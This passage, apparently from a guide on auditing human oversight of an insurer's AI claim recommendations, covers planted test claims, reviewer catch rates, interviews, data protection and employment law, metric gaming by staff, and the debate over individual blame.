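P caught 15% of the wrong recommendations, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 30%. This is far enough below the 55% average to remain convincing after allowing for the auditor having tested 24 people. P decided 75% of similar claims correctly with no recommendation on screen, so the wrong recommendations seem to have lowered P's accuracy by about 60 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 34 to 76. The auditor can conclude that P over-relies on the AI and that a lack of skill with claims is not the main cause.

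Q rejected right and wrong recommendations equally often. The numbers are small, but Q's overrides seem to have little to do with whether the AI is right. The earlier screening had shown nothing unusual about Q.

Planting must stop immediately if a planted claim triggers a real payment or letter. It should also stop if reviewers can recognise the planted claims. The auditor can check this by asking some reviewers afterwards to pick out the tests. If the insurer cannot plant claims safely, reviewers can work through the same 100 claims in a training session, but the auditor should use those results only to decide whom to help first.

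### Interviews and the report

The auditor interviews P, Q and several reviewers chosen at random, so that an invitation does not single anyone out. Suppose P explains that their team leader asks to see every override before the decision goes out. The planted claims can help test this explanation. The other five members of P's team together caught 70 of 200 wrong recommendations (35%), while the rest of the office, apart from Q, caught 66%.

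This supports P's account, though the team leader may also have trained the team badly or given it too much work. The auditor can conclude that something about the team probably contributes to the problem. If the insurer dropped the approval rule and the team's catch rate rose, P's account would be much stronger.

Suppose Q says that a manager once circulated a list of the reviewers with the fewest overrides, and that Q has added a few overrides each week since. Q might not say this if the answer could lead to a disciplinary hearing. The auditor therefore has to explain before the interview who will see the answers and how they may use them. If the insurer won't agree to any limits, the auditor should leave out the interviews and report that the causes remain unknown.

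The report should give each estimate with its interval, state how many people the auditor tested, and describe any claims left out. The board needs the results for the whole office, managers need them by team, and each reviewer should receive their own results with a chance to challenge the answer to any planted claim. A reviewer who finds a policy clause the experts missed has shown that the experts' answer to that claim was wrong.

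The auditor should not conclude from P's low catch rate alone that P's decisions were solely automated. Meaningful involvement does not depend on being right, so someone who reads the whole file and accepts a wrong recommendation may still satisfy the law. The low catch rate is a reason to check whether P opened and considered the evidence, which the insurer's lawyers would need to know before deciding whether the decisions were solely automated.

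### Rules on monitoring staff

The audit creates detailed records about reviewers, who have data protection rights of their own. The insurer needs a lawful basis for collecting the data, and consent is usually a poor one because staff cannot easily refuse their employer. The insurer must tell staff what it collects and why, keep no more than it needs, and give them access to their own results. If it kept logs for security or to run the service, it should reassess them before using them to judge individuals.

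Systematic monitoring of staff will often require a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks and how the organisation will reduce them. AP also expects organisations to record in this assessment how far people take part in automated decisions, and at what stage. The insurer may therefore already have an assessment that describes the review, but it would have to add the risks to reviewers.

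Employment law varies more between countries. In Germany, a works council, which represents employees within a company, has a say in introducing technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance, so an insurer there could not introduce individual scoring on its own. In the UK, if an employee dismissed because of their score claimed unfair dismissal, the employer would generally have to show that it had a fair reason and followed a fair procedure.

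The AI Act adds duties if an employer in the EU uses AI to do the monitoring, because its high-risk list includes AI that evaluates workers' performance and behaviour. From December 2027, employers will have to inform workers and their representatives before using such a system, and assign someone to oversee it. A spreadsheet that counts overrides would probably not qualify as AI. The Act already bans systems that infer workers' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons, so an employer could not use one to judge how engaged reviewers are.

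A manager who reads AI-generated ratings of reviewers is also relying on an AI output. The ICO gives the example of a factory that automatically sets a worker's pay using productivity predictions, which counts as solely automated decision-making. In another example, a human resources manager reviews data from a clocking-in system before issuing a warning for lateness, which counts as meaningful involvement. If the insurer automatically sent everyone with a score below 40% to a disciplinary process, it could fail the test that its claims reviewers have to meet.

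Even where the law does not require consultation, the insurer should discuss the plan with staff or their union before starting. Staff may know about obstacles that managers don't, such as P's team leader asking to see every override. AP warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm openly, and suggests that organisations can help prevent this by how they carry out and explain the monitoring. An agreement could cover who sees individual results, when the insurer will delete them, and how much evidence it needs before taking any action.

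The audit also takes a lot of staff time. At 30 minutes each, the 480 second reviews take 240 hours, and settling about 80 disagreements takes another 40. The planted claims take 50 hours of each reviewer's time, or 1,200 hours in total. Together this is about 10% of the time the office spends on claims in six months. The blind review alone would take about 2% and would show how well the office catches errors, but it would not have identified P's over-reliance or Q's random overrides. An insurer with only minor claims might reasonably choose the blind review alone, whereas a disability benefits office would have a stronger case for the full audit.

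### When staff learn what the auditor counts

Once staff know that managers count overrides, they can override more often without checking anything. Reviewer Q made 108 overrides in six months. If Q chose them at random, about nine corrected a wrong recommendation and 99 replaced a right one, so Q made about 91 more wrong decisions than if they had accepted every recommendation. The average reviewer also made about 108 overrides, but around 53 of those corrected a wrong recommendation.

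The insurer can detect this by checking whether the overrides were right. In a random sample of 40 of Q's overrides, the auditor would expect about three to be right, compared with about 20 in a sample of the same size from the average reviewer. This check takes around 20 hours, plus the time to settle disagreements, and needs no planted claims. The auditor should use it alongside the blind review, which also covers acceptances.

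The ICO expects organisations to log overrides and the reasons for them. This makes random overrides harder to disguise, but reviewers may respond by overriding less, as the Polish job counsellors probably did when they had to justify every change. The AP recommends tracking how often reviewers reject outputs as "a starting point for further investigation". That is a sensible use of the rejection rate, but setting a target for it would encourage staff to behave like Q.

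Staff can also manipulate records of review times and opened files, or reject anything that looks like a test. The best protection is to score staff on both the wrong recommendations they reject and the right ones they accept, because random overrides do not improve the combined score. The insurer should also avoid attaching bonuses or penalties to any single measure.

### The dispute over individual blame

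Some critics think that scrutinising individual reviewers targets the wrong people. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), M. C. Elish argues that people close to an automated system can take the blame for failures over which they had little control. She compares them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash, except that they protect the technology and the organisation behind it instead of the driver. P could easily end up in this position if the insurer reported P's score without mentioning the team leader's rule.

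Ben Green objects to the safeguard itself in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and concluded that people are often unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. The policies can then make a flawed algorithm look acceptable, while the agencies and vendors responsible for it avoid accountability. AP reports that Green and Ben Wagner, another researcher on human oversight, discussed this danger at a 2024 event. AP also warns that human intervention can act as "a band-aid on a process that is already fundamentally broken".

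Much of the evidence supports them. Trained physicians followed flawed advice, professional recruiters did not prevent discrimination by an AI, and people miss rare errors more often than common ones. If almost everyone in an office misses most wrong outputs, ranking staff by how many they miss will achieve little. The insurer would do better to change the screen, the workload or the approval rules, or to stop using the AI for those claims.

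However, an average can hide people who catch nothing. Suppose two offices each have 20 reviewers and catch 55% of wrong recommendations. In one, every reviewer catches 55%, while in the other, 11 reviewers catch every wrong recommendation they see and nine catch none. The review does not protect customers whose cases go to those nine. The ICO's approach applies to each decision, so the insurer could not defend the nine by pointing to the 11.

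Individual data can protect staff as well as expose them. From P's 14 overrides alone, the insurer might have concluded that P was lazy. The planted claims showed that P could judge claims well without a recommendation, and that P's whole team had a similar problem. An organisation that measures only the average might send everyone on a training course and leave the approval rule in place.

One compromise is to collect individual data but report it by team. An outside auditor could hold the names, give each reviewer their own results and delete the link between names and scores after an agreed period. This works less well in very small teams, where a manager can often guess who is responsible for a low figure. It also needs an exception for serious risks to customers, and the insurer and its staff should define that exception before they see any results.

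Green proposes that before agencies use an algorithm, they should have to show that it is appropriate and that there is evidence people can oversee it as planned. This makes measurement more important, because an agency would need something like the planted claims to produce that evidence. His argument is therefore a strong reason to examine the system first and publish what the audit finds about it, but a weaker reason not to measure individuals at all.

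### What the insurer could do with the results

The evidence for redesign is the strongest because it comes from many people. The insurer has results on 200 planted claims from P's five colleagues and 40 from P, and all of them indicate a problem in that team. It can remove the approval rule for a random half of claims and compare the results. It also has reason to ask why reviewers across the office reject right recommendations as often as they correct wrong ones.

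The insurer needs less certainty to train P than to discipline P, because training someone by mistake does little harm. If P's low score were partly bad luck, P would lose an afternoon practising on past claims. The training should still match the cause of the low score. P already decides claims well without a recommendation, so a course on policy wording would probably be wasted, but practice in forming a view before looking at the recommendation might help. The insurer should then test P on new claims.

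A catch rate alone does not justify disciplining P. Forty planted claims can be enough to distinguish P from the average, but not to establish why P missed the errors or to estimate P's true catch rate precisely. Punishment could also make the problem worse. AP advises letting reviewers go against an algorithm without being punished for a mistake, though it accepts that wrong decisions can still have consequences.

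Q's case is different because Q admitted overriding the AI on claims without a reason, which harmed customers whose claims the AI had judged correctly. The insurer could investigate this as possible misconduct through its normal procedure, unless it had promised to keep the interview out of disciplinary proceedings. It would have to prove what Q did in particular claims and give Q a chance to respond. It should also consider that a manager's list encouraged the behaviour.

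The insurer also has to put things right for its customers, because P accepted perhaps 82 wrong recommendations in six months and some claimants will have gone without money they were owed. The ICO expects organisations to have a process for re-reviewing decisions, for example if there is "one rogue human reviewer". P doesn't really fit that description, but the insurer should still reopen the claims that P refused on the AI's recommendation. If there were 360 of them, checking them all would take about 180 hours.
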